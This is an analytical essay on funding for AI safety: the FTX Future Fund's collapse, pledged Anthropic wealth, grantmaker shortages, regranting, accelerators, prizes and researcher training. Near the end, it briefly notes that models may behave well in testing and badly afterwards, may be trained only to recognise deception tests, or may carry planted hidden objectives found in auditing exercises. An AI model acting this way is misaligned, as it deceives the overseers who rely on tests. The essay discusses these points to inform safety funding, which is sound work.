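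In this example, the field does more good per dollar because the new projects are better than the ones they replace. But people both above and below the funding bar have had to abandon careers and plans as a result. Nobody has measured how far the bar rose or how many people left.

### Separating absorption from fraud

The fund's grantmaking did not cause the fraud at FTX, and a fund that spent a year examining each proposal would have lost its donor on the same day. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that AI safety could not use the money or that fast grantmaking fails.

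The fraud also raises the question of how carefully grantees and advisers should examine donors. Comments under the resignation statement suggest that some people had reasons for doubt. A former Alameda employee recalled telling at least a handful of people, after a mass departure in 2018, that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but thought they had taken it as exaggeration. Another former employee called him reckless and unpleasant but disputed that there had been an elaborate conspiracy. A member of Lightcone's team said that almost everyone they had asked expected him to lie more than most people, though none expected fraud on this scale. Lightcone took the money anyway, partly because this left other funders with more to spend elsewhere.

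These recollections were written in the days after the collapse, when hindsight was strong. They are useful mainly for showing that warnings reached individuals but either did not reach or did not persuade the people deciding whether to take the money.

The June figures are better evidence on absorption, and they look fairly discouraging. The fund had hoped the open call would attract technology founders who sympathized with its aims but were not yet working on them. Few applied, and most of the promising proposals came from people already in the field or the movement. When the fund called for projects that could eventually spend very large sums, applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once. Beckstead's team wanted projects that started small and grew after early success, but received hardly any. Regranting did better, as most of its grants went to projects the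 staff would not have known about, but more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

The open call may have been too short for a fair test. One reader of the June update doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement to develop a fundable idea. Another, who followed both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline. A year-long call, or one repeated every few months, might have found more new founders.

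Almost nobody has evaluated the grants, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The staff planned to review the regranting programme when its trial ended around the start of October, which left them about six weeks before FTX collapsed. They also planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants more thoroughly. In the June update, they were assessing their own recent decisions, when few of the projects had produced any results.

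A better evaluation of the fund's grants might still be possible. The fund partly randomized who received a regranting budget and who could only make recommendations, so a researcher with its records could compare the grants that each group produced. A reader of the June update also suggested waiting some years, then comparing proposals that had just passed the fund's cut-off with those that had just missed it. The collapse complicates both methods because many successful applicants may never have received all their money.

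The surge lasted only about nine months, which limits what anyone can learn from it even with good records. That is long enough to see how quickly money goes out, but too short to see whether a new researcher becomes productive or a small organization can grow to a hundred people. The fund also never reached the amounts that would have seriously strained its capacity to spend well.

### How the Anthropic money compares

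The most important difference is the source of the wealth. Anthropic earns revenue from a product, and its founders and staff own their shares legitimately. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a detection project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that donations from those shares would be safe from clawback even if the whole AI industry collapsed. A listed company must also publish audited accounts, which gives charities a way to check their donors' wealth that they lacked with FTX.

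Four people at FTX funded the Future Fund, while thousands of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares, so one person's disgrace or change of heart would not end all the giving. A fall in the share price would still reduce the value of all the pledges.

The people involved also have similar outlooks. In 2022 effective altruists supplied the money, staffed the fund and made up most of the promising applicants, so they could agree quickly but were less likely to notice a shared mistake. Transformer describes the same risk of groupthink in 2026, because many of the nonprofits that monitor AI companies employ people with a worldview similar to that of Anthropic's staff.

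Finally, most of the Anthropic money has been promised but not paid, and the Future Fund's grantees found that they couldn't count on even an approved grant until the money arrived. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, expects most of Anthropic's employees to keep their word. Even if he is right, a safety group that hires now because it expects donations in 2028 would need another source of money for salaries if the donations came late.

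## The shortage of people who evaluate grants

In 2022 the Future Fund relied on other funders' staff to help judge its proposals. Those funders now say they have too few grantmakers to spend their own money well. They are probably right that they lack staff to search for new projects, which takes the most staff time. But almost all the evidence comes from people who make grants or are trying to hire grantmakers.

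### One grant from start to finish

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant moves through the largest funder. A grant investigator, Coefficient's term for a grantmaker, usually begins by contacting a person or group whose work looks promising. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note, and senior colleagues decide whether the idea deserves more time. Investigators often skip this step for renewals and for proposals from an open call.

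The investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Large or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the group would do, what might go wrong and how it would use different amounts of money. Grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with the applicants, because applicants have an incentive to overstate their own record, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an 80,000 Hours career guide. In AI safety, grantmakers rely more on judgment and the results of similar grants than on cost-effectiveness calculations.

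The investigator then writes a fuller case, and managers usually decide within two weeks. Coefficient recommends the grant to the organization that holds the money, such as Good Ventures, which does its own legal checks. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for an individual or an American nonprofit, 50 days for an American university and 76 days for a foreign one. An American nonprofit can therefore expect to wait two to four months in all, and a foreign university four to six.

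After payment, the investigator usually checks on progress every six months. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation, though often a shorter one. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the animal welfare team prefers two-year grants and starts renewals at least three months before the money runs out. If the AI teams keep a similar cycle, an investigator who makes 20 new grants a year and considers half of them for renewal will have ten extra investigations a year from the third year on.

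Coefficient Giving shortened this process in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. He has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so nobody had to spend weeks assessing his ability.

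Other funders work to fixed deadlines. Foresight Institute's *AI safety* programme collects applications each quarter, has at least three advisers review each one and aims to decide within eight weeks. An applicant who just misses a deadline therefore waits about five months for a decision. Proposals for *Safety Research Grants* from the AI company Thinking Machines include a one-page summary, and the company promises to review them within a week of the deadline.

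### How much money one grantmaker can place

A simple formula connects staff to spending:

money placed = grantmakers × grants each decides per year × average grant

Jake Mendel, who had joined Coefficient's technical safety team a year earlier, reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024. It was on course for more than $140 million in 2025, when it had three grant investigators, or about $47 million each. At that rate, granting $2 billion a year would take about 43 investigators, and granting the generous estimate of $5.4 billion a year from Anthropic's founders would take about 116.

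Most grantmakers place much less than those on Mendel's team. Coefficient told applicants in spring 2026 that each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk teams was responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year. At $10 million each, placing $2 billion a year would take 200 people. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the grants. Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025, at an average of about $1.8 million. To place $47 million at that size, a grantmaker would have to decide 26 grants a year, with four or five open at any time if each took two months. Longview Philanthropy's grants are smaller. It directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects across all its causes in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, so a grantmaker there would have to decide almost one grant a week to place the same amount.

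The usual estimate of the number of AI safety grantmakers comes from Julian Hazell, who moved from Coefficient to the Astralis Foundation in 2026. In March he guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigated and recommended grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on it and had little confidence in the result. Manifund's table from the summer lists about 110 staff at eleven funders, including 70 at Coefficient, but seems to include people who do not evaluate grants.

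If Hazell is right, the $566 million that donors gave in 2025 came to between $9 million and $19 million per grantmaker. With the same number of grantmakers, the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would come to between $31 million and $62 million each, more than three times as much.

The number of people they fund has grown much less. Safety organizations had about 1,100 staff in late 2025, or 18 to 37 for every grantmaker. A grantmaker could know most of that many people personally. So there are probably enough grantmakers to keep track of the existing field, but too few to find good uses for money it cannot spend.

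### The evidence for a shortage

The best evidence of this shortage comes from Coefficient's hiring. Mendel wrote that as the technical team tripled its headcount, its grants also roughly tripled, and the team thought that the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same". That claim covers the weakest grants as well as the average. If the weakest grants of 2025 were as good as the weakest of 2024, the funding bar had not fallen, and more staff could have placed more money earlier.

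But the opportunities may also have improved during the year. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) expected technical safety research to become more productive as models grew capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about their dangers. Some projects Coefficient funded in 2025 may not have been worth funding, or may not have existed, a year earlier.

Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, also admitted that its spending on technical safety in 2024, about $50 million by his count, had been too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior people, including an outside expert to run the programme, and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. Only the hiring problem is a shortage of grantmakers, since a funder with plenty of staff would also have held back if it doubted that the work was useful.

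People were complaining about this shortage before the current boom. In *New roles on my team*, an earlier head of the technical team put the previous year's grants at about $25 million and thought that more staff could "pretty readily" double the total or more. The total has since more than quintupled. Hazell recalled that at Coefficient he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get turned down or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly, so it is unclear how many should have been funded.

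Coefficient also has trouble filling the jobs. When Mendel got his offer, he learned that he was the only candidate left. In May 2026 Coefficient extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer new staff than planned. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year.

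### Grantmakers as judges of their own grants

Mendel and Muehlhauser were both advertising jobs. The other Coefficient grantmaker who backed Mendel's claims in the comments was judging a colleague's work. 80,000 Hours reports that several other funders feared they could not hire enough people, but it gets most of its money from Coefficient, and the guide's author used to work there. Many of the 2025 grants had hardly begun when Mendel wrote in November, so the claim about impact was mainly a forecast.

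Coefficient could check this fairly cheaply by giving outside researchers a mix of proposals from 2024 and 2025, with the year and the decision hidden, and asking them to score each one. If it kept a list of the proposals it rejected for lack of time, the same reviewers could judge how many deserved funding.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted part of the story for another reason. He commented on Muehlhauser's post that he could name five organizations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. The fund hires temporary evaluators who study such organizations for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

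Muehlhauser replied that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons. Some groups want money from other donors so that they depend less on Coefficient, and some could use more money productively but not well enough to clear its bar. Others were waiting in a queue for renewal, or had recently been funded by Coefficient, which could not check each new request every few months. Extra staff would help only in the last two cases, and he did not say how common those were.

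His more persuasive point was that his new staff would probably spend most of their time working out what the field lacks, designing an organization to supply it and recruiting a founder. Muehlhauser's team calls this active grantmaking, and it takes far more time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for it.

Adding grantmakers also helps less if they know too little. One commenter on Mendel's post, after three calls with Coefficient, argued that most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest alignment problems. He thought that adding one person with that understanding might double the amount of really well-directed money. Mendel's colleague made a milder version of this argument, writing that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory.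 The formula treats grantmakers as interchangeable, but one who opens up a neglected subject may be worth several who do not.

### Larger grants to groups that funders already know

A funder that cannot hire can still place more money by making each grant larger. Of all the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient had made by September 2026, it made more than half that year. Mendel and a colleague recommended the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. That grant is as large as 40 average grants from 2025, and even a six-month investigation by two people takes far less work than 40 separate investigations.

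Redwood has a track record, so any one such grant may carry little risk. But a funder that mainly enlarges old grants will miss people it has never heard of. Coefficient's first grant to MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for a summer programme that some students ran on the side. The first cohort had five fellows, and recent ones have had around 100. Many grants of that size achieve little, and Coefficient is more likely to remember its successes, but a funder looking only for $20 million grants would not have made this one.

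People who make small requests can also be capable of larger projects. Mendel says the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a more ambitious project. They founded Theorem, a startup that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, and told Mendel that they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Theorem has since raised money at a high valuation, which shows that investors like it but is little evidence of whether it makes AI safer.

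Whole subjects can be neglected in the same way. Berger wrote that protecting AI models from theft had lacked a clear owner at Coefficient for years, although it had recognized the subject's importance early. Larger grants to interpretability groups would not have filled this gap.

### Training and recruiting grantmakers

Few places teach people to evaluate grants. 80,000 Hours found two: a programme in philanthropy by the charity Ambitious Impact, and the Astra Fellowship, which has included projects linked to grantmaking. *What's wrong with grantmaking* is by someone who is preparing a course on AI safety grantmaking. Outsiders can practise on the reports that Effective Altruism Funds publishes about its decisions, but funders keep most of their reasoning in private documents. A fellowship inside a funder would let trainees read those documents and see how senior staff reacted to them.

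Funders disagree about how much experience a new grantmaker needs. Hazell once said that grantmakers should have perhaps six years of work experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, since four members of his team joined early in their careers and moved a great deal of money within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser can take on only a limited number of beginners before he needs more experienced managers to supervise them, so a large class of trainees would not solve the shortage within a year.

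People from other fields could shorten the wait. According to 80,000 Hours, an experienced grantmaker at a large foundation or an expert in computer security may need only a basic grounding in AI safety. Hiring them should work best for grants in policy, communications and security. Evaluators for technical grants are harder to recruit, because Mendel's team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of those people would rather do research. Each hire also means one fewer researcher for some laboratory. Mendel expected the team to lower its standards slightly for the 2025 round, but feared that a large drop would do diffuse damage for years.

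Funders can also save their existing staff time. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), an open call with about $40 million to give over five months, first asked applicants for only 300 words, so that staff could reject unsuitable ideas before anyone wrote a full proposal. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests judging projects and people separately, since someone with a good idea may be the wrong person to carry it out.

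One open call can bring in 500 projects. AI tools could sort them, summarize each applicant's earlier work and draft some of the paperwork, but they would be less useful for getting a frank reference from a former colleague or persuading a researcher to leave a well-paid job. Coefficient credits its faster decisions in 2026 to shorter investigations and fewer approvals, and does not mention AI tools. Applicants have the same tools, so the number of proposals may grow as fast as funders' capacity to review them.

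### When funders wait for one another

Adding grantmakers will speed up funding less if each waits to see what the others do. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, listed "funder chicken" among the faults of current grantmaking in 2025. Suppose a new group needs $1 million and two funders think it is worth funding. Each would rather the other paid, because it could then spend its own million on something else. If both wait three months, the group's founder may take another job. Coefficient once gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower.

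Funders also wait because they learn from each other's refusals. If several others have passed on a proposal, they may have noticed a flaw. This is a form of adverse selection. But Coefficient may have passed because nobody had time to read the proposal or because Good Ventures avoids the subject, and an outside donor often cannot tell why. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund its reason in each case. This would take little effort, though some reasons rest on private information that Coefficient could not easily share.

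Some of this information already spreads informally. Coefficient Giving's investigators are often close to other funders and to grantees, so it makes them list their relationships and financial interests. Those contacts can spread justified and unfair warnings equally quickly.

Shared rounds give donors less reason to wait, because several donors consider the same applications on the same timetable. Lightcone Commons allowed two months between the August deadline for its first round and its recommendations, and plans four rounds a year. Two months is still too long for somebody whose job offer expires next week, and a regrantor is quicker because they can decide alone.

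## New foundations, regrantors and prizes

Donors who doubt that existing funders can hire fast enough can set up a foundation, pay into a pooled fund, give trusted individuals budgets to make grants, invest in start-ups on standard terms or offer a prize. These options need very different amounts of skilled labour per dollar, and they favour different projects.

| Channel | Who decides | Staff time per dollar | What it favours | Where it fails |
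|---|---|---|---|---|
| New foundation | Its board and new programme staff | High, unless grants are very large | The founder's or board's interests | Hires its experts from other funders |
| Multi-donor fund | The fund's staff | About the same as ordinary grantmaking | Projects within a shared remit | Many donors rely on one judgment |
| Regranting | Chosen individuals | Low for the funder, higher for regrantors | People the regrantors know | Budgets are small |
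| Standard-terms funding | A few partners, choosing in batches | Low | Founders who can attract investors | Much safety work has no customers |
| Prize or advance market commitment | A test, or judges | Low with a test, high with judges | Results that someone can check | The sponsor must define success in advance |

### New foundations

The Navigation Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, gave $4 million in its first year and over $60 million by 2025. Only part of the money goes to AI safety, because the fund also supports animal welfare, criminal justice reform and open science. Its giving has grown quickly for a foundation but is still small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget.

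The OpenAI Foundation has grown faster and is far richer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. After it set up a for-profit business, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). A restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control of the company. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported from a tax filing that the foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and a stake in the company worth $167 billion at the end.

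The foundation's grants have risen steeply since then, but few of those it has described went to AI safety. In 2024 it gave $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Nearly all of the 2025 money, $40.5 million, went to 208 community groups, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation then approved $1 billion of commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

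| Year | Grants | Known AI safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | At least $1.95 million |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Close to zero |
| 2026 | $1 billion committed in eight months | Unknown |

A billion dollars is only about 0.6 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. A private foundation with a stake that large would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally one. It also cannot easily sell its shares until OpenAI lists on the stock market.

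The foundation's AI safety money comes from its AI Resilience programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. In June, Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalizing more than $130 million of grants in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He did not give a breakdown, but an equal split would give model safety about $33 million. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is plausible if the programme roughly doubled after June and if biosecurity and cybersecurity count as AI safety. For model safety alone, it is probably much too high.

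One of the foundation's grants shows how a new funder can put money to use without waiting for new researchers. SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* describes a $17.2 million grant to cut the time from collecting a sample to detecting a new pathogen from 14 days to three. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but processed far fewer because it could not afford the materials. Money can fix that kind of shortage almost immediately. Most AI safety research has no comparable idle capacity, since its main cost is people.

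The OpenAI Foundation's board and programme heads decide on grants. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported in June that the foundation still had no executive director, and that all but one of its directors also had a vote on the company's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on both boards. In August the foundation was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations, and called its team "still small". Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, joined the foundation's board in September.

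A small team can commit a billion dollars in eight months only if some of the commitments are very large. The OpenAI Foundation set aside an initial $250 million for research on jobs and the economy and announced $100 million of life sciences grants. It spends far less through small grants. In October, 163 community groups shared $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). These grants are unrestricted, which probably saves the foundation some negotiation and monitoring.

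New foundations also hire skilled people away from old ones. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences programme, previously directed more than $500 million of grants at Coefficient. His move did not increase the number of experienced grantmakers in philanthropy as a whole.

### Funds that serve many donors

Coefficient, Longview and Astralis all take money from several donors, and their staff choose the grants. This saves the donors time, since a software engineer with $5 million to give does not have to learn how to judge interpretability research. It does little to reduce the grantmakers' work, because someone must still carry out each investigation, even if several donors share its cost.

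A new fund adds capacity when it attracts money or staff that the older funds could not. Some donors do not want to give through Coefficient because it is so closely tied to Moskovitz and Tuna. Others want a fund that will support groups Coefficient turned down. If Astralis only pays for projects in Coefficient's queue, they get money sooner, but Astralis adds little new judgment about what to fund.

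Governments can run shared funds too. The UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund for alignment research, The Alignment Project, typically awards between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing time and expert advice. OpenAI the company gave it $7.5 million in February and has no say in who receives the money, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI can still decline to contribute again.

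Company-backed funds have been small so far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them just over $5 million. That is about one grant for every ten proposals, at roughly half a million dollars per grant. At that rate, placing $1 billion would take about 2,000 grants and 20,000 proposals.

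### Regrantors and standard terms

Regranting gives funding decisions to people who already know the work. On Manifund, a regrantor posts each grant publicly with a short explanation, and Manifund's staff mainly check that it is legal and unlikely to do harm. The regrantor may already have worked with the applicant and can decide in days. Regranting saved the Future Fund a lot of staff time.

That saving doesn't count the regrantors' own time. Most good regrantors are working researchers or run organizations, so grantmaking takes time away from their safety work. Their budgets also limit how much they can distribute. If each handled $1 million a year, placing $1 billion a year would take 1,000 regrantors, nearly as many people as the roughly 1,100 who worked at safety organizations in late 2025. A funder could give each regrantor $10 million, but a researcher with that much to distribute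 would be close to a full-time grantmaker.

Regranting is best for small, early projects, such as paying someone for six months to work on an unusual idea. Its main weakness is that regrantors fund people they know, including friends and former colleagues. Publicly explaining grants helps because outsiders can object to them. But a regrantor in Berkeley will still hear about few promising people in Nairobi or São Paulo.

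Accelerators save labour by offering every company the same deal. Y Combinator, the best-known start-up accelerator, invests a standard $500,000 in each company and accepts fewer than 1 per cent of applicants. Its partners do not negotiate terms or write a long case for each investment. They can tolerate mistakes because other investors soon decide which companies deserve more money, and a few big successes make up for losses on the rest.

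Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact run much smaller accelerators for AI safety. The accelerator model should work for start-ups that sell monitoring tools or computer security, because customers can judge whether a product is useful. A group studying whether future models might deceive their overseers has few customers, so it must go back to Coefficient or another grantmaker for its second year of funding, and the accelerator has only delayed the grantmaker's evaluation. Accelerators also need a lot of founders. At $500,000 each, $100 million would pay for 200 new organizations, and the whole field had 113 in the 2025 count.

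### Prizes and advance market commitments

A grant pays in advance for work that looks promising, while pull funding pays only for a delivered result. The sponsor announces a target and a price, and anyone may try. Contestants bear the risk of failure. The sponsor does not need to find them first, which looks attractive in a field whose funders struggle to find new people.

The best-known successful prize is the Ansari X Prize. In 1996 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft able to carry three people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered and spent more than $100 million between them. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004, after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent more than $20 million on it. A prize can attract ten times its value in spending if entrants also want fame, a business or the pleasure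 of building a spacecraft.

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, was less successful. It offered $20 million to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. The organizers extended the deadline several times, and the contest ended in March 2018 without a winner. SpaceIL, an Israeli entrant, still attempted a landing in 2019, but its spacecraft crashed. Google kept most of its money, but it took more than ten years to learn that the contest had failed, which is too slow for a donor worried about the next five years.

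In an advance market commitment, funders promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or that companies make too little of. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return they received a further $3.50 on early doses, up to a limit that depended on how much they promised to supply.

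The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three vaccines had qualified and that more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The subsidy was about $2,100 per life saved. That figure excludes the basic price of the doses, and some of the children would have received a vaccine later anyway. Companies already had suitable vaccines on sale or in late trials when the commitment began, so the money mostly paid for more production. The program is weaker evidence that such a promise can lead to a technology nobody knows how to make.

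Nan Ransohoff, who estimated the size of the AI fortunes, led a similar effort for the climate. Frontier, which she launched in 2022, committed $925 million to buying permanent carbon removal by 2030. Its buyers can measure results in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI safety funders have no comparable unit.

### What AI safety prizes have produced

The AI safety field has run several contests, all small. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make a model report what it knows, even when users would prefer a different answer. It received 197 proposals. Thirty-two won between $5,000 and $20,000, and another 24 received $1,000. Nobody solved the problem, though the judges had not expected a full solution. They paid out $274,000, or about $1,400 for each proposal they had to read and try to refute, whereas an investigator at Coefficient placed $47 million in grants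 in a year.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, had a more measurable target. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal dangers that grow with scale. The organizers received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes. Google researchers then tested the 11 winning tasks on a still larger model, and performance recovered on six. The winning tasks had met the prize's definition, but most had not revealed a lasting trend.

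The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench contest split $250,000 among eight benchmarks in 2025. The entries were easier to judge because a benchmark is a finished product that judges can run. However, several winners were already academic papers and might well have existed without the prize.

Manifund ran an essay prize in 2026 on how donors should handle the coming funding. It paid $500 plus a bonus for first places. The organizer liked 12 essays and filtered out many entries they called "slop", according to *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. Entrants can now produce a passable essay with AI in minutes, but judges still need time to tell whether it contains a good idea. A judged contest can therefore take as much staff time as an open call.

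These contests paid less than $1 million in total, so they are poor evidence about a $100 million prize. A prize that large might attract professional teams that ignore $10,000 prizes, but they would have to trust the sponsor to pay. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its forecasts about AI, and FTX collapsed seven weeks later. Anthropic's founders can revoke their giving pledges, so serious teams would want to see the money in a separate account before starting work.

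### Why success is hard to define

Success is harder to verify in alignment research than it was for the Ansari X Prize, whose sponsors could check the result with radar. A sponsor of alignment research wants a system that pursues its developers' goals even when it could pursue others undetected. No existing test measures this directly, because a model may behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

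Suppose a donor promises $100 million for a training method that removes deception, as measured by published tests. Teams would train their models to pass those tests, and the winning method might only teach a model to recognize them. The donor could keep the tests secret, but then teams would know less about the goal. Expert judges could look for tricks, but they are the same scarce people who evaluate grants. Contestants would also invest less if they could not predict the judges' verdict.

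Prizes for finding planted flaws partly solve the problem of judging entries. The sponsor trains a model with a hidden objective and pays the teams that find it. Judging is easy because the sponsor already knows the answer. Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise in 2025, and three of four teams discovered the objective. But a team that can find a deliberately planted objective may still miss one that arose by accident in training, and safety researchers worry more about the accidental kind.

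Pull funding is better suited to work with a clear specification. A donor could pay for a mathematical proof that a piece of software is secure, since a computer can check the proof, or for an independent team to reproduce a paper's main result. Once there is a standard for a good audit, a commitment to buy audits at a fixed price might persuade more firms to offer them.

Most alignment targets clear enough for a prize are small. If a typical bounty pays $250,000, spending $100 million takes 400 bounties, each with its own rules and a check on the result. A single $100 million prize would need far less administration, but nobody has yet proposed an alignment target clear enough to justify one. Until somebody does, prizes are unlikely to absorb more than a small part of the new money.

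### Which agendas would grow

Coefficient claims to offer outside donors two to five times the value of Good Ventures' marginal grants, which is arithmetically plausible. In the earlier example of ten $1 million projects and a bar of 5, suppose Good Ventures will not fund the projects scoring 15 and 10. An outside donor who funds them gets two to three times the return on Good Ventures' last dollar. After those $2 million, the best project left scores 3. A multiple that is right for the next few million dollars can therefore be far too high for the next billion.

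New donors fill some of these gaps. In the first half of 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants to strengthen AI policy and governments' ability to test models. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls and a newsroom to defend Britain's position on AI safety. A large American funder might decide that such a small, political grant abroad was not worth the effort.

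Independent judgment also reduces mistakes. Suppose three funders each judge a project correctly 70 per cent of the time. If they decide separately and follow the majority, they are right about 78 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent if two of them copy the third. A hundred new donors from Anthropic could make the field much less dependent on Moskovitz, but they will add little independent judgment if they all follow the same two or three advisers.

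Funders are tempted to copy one another when money arrives faster than they can evaluate projects. A grant from a respected funder is an easily checked sign of quality, so the next funder follows and the group soon has more money than it can use. Hurried reviewers also favor well-written proposals from familiar kinds of organization because they can understand them quickly. AI tools now make it easy to write proposals well, so funders may rely more on references and prestigious employers. People without those connections would then find it harder to get a first grant, even with far more money available.

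Critics expect donors with ties to AI companies to favour uncontroversial technical work over groups that campaign against the companies or press for strict laws. The evidence so far partly supports them. The Frontier Model Forum's grants went to technical projects such as monitors for scheming AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation's four resilience areas do not include regulation, although Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models. Anthropic has ruled out political giving from its Public Benefit Fund. In August, OpenAI the company funded think tank work on AI's effects on the economy and society. Recipients ranged from the American Enterprise Institute on the right to the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026).

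These choices could reflect the donors' sincere priorities as much as their commercial interests. A better test would be whether a lab-linked foundation ever gives a large, unrestricted grant to a group that has publicly opposed the lab, and none of the grants described here comes close.

Some of the bias also comes from recipients such as METR, which turn these donors down. SecureBio, which also evaluates AI models, accepted a grant from the OpenAI Foundation that can pay only for its pathogen detection work. Its AI evaluation team has separate leaders and budgets, and the grant places no limits on what SecureBio may publish. These arrangements protect the evaluators from direct pressure, but the organization as a whole would still suffer if the foundation did not renew such a large grant.

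The overall effect on research depends on how independent funders react. If the OpenAI Foundation pays for $100 million of technical work that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, Coefficient can move $100 million to watchdogs and policy groups that the foundation avoids. If Coefficient keeps its current allocation, the extra money goes almost entirely to technical research, and critics of the AI companies receive a smaller share of the field's funding.

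## How fast researchers and mentors can be trained

Most AI safety funding pays for people's time, so the field can use more money only as fast as it can train people or hire them from elsewhere. It has plenty of newcomers but too few experienced researchers to supervise them, and experienced researchers take years to train.

### From a first course to a job

Many newcomers start with a free online course. BlueDot Impact taught its first AI safety course to 400 people in 2022 and trained 3,500 in 2024. It reports over 10,000 for 2026, which may be a running total. Some people then go to a bootcamp. ML4Good runs nine-day bootcamps for about 20 people each and looks for applicants who have already finished a course like BlueDot's.

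A place in a mentored fellowship is much harder to get. MATS, the largest programme of this kind, lasts 12 weeks. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. A language model screened out clearly unqualified applicants, and 1,059 people reached the final stage. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants, and 108 people accepted.

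Anthropic started its six-month fellowship with a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, put the fellowship's acceptance rate at about 2 per cent in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Between a quarter and a half of earlier fellows received job offers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026).

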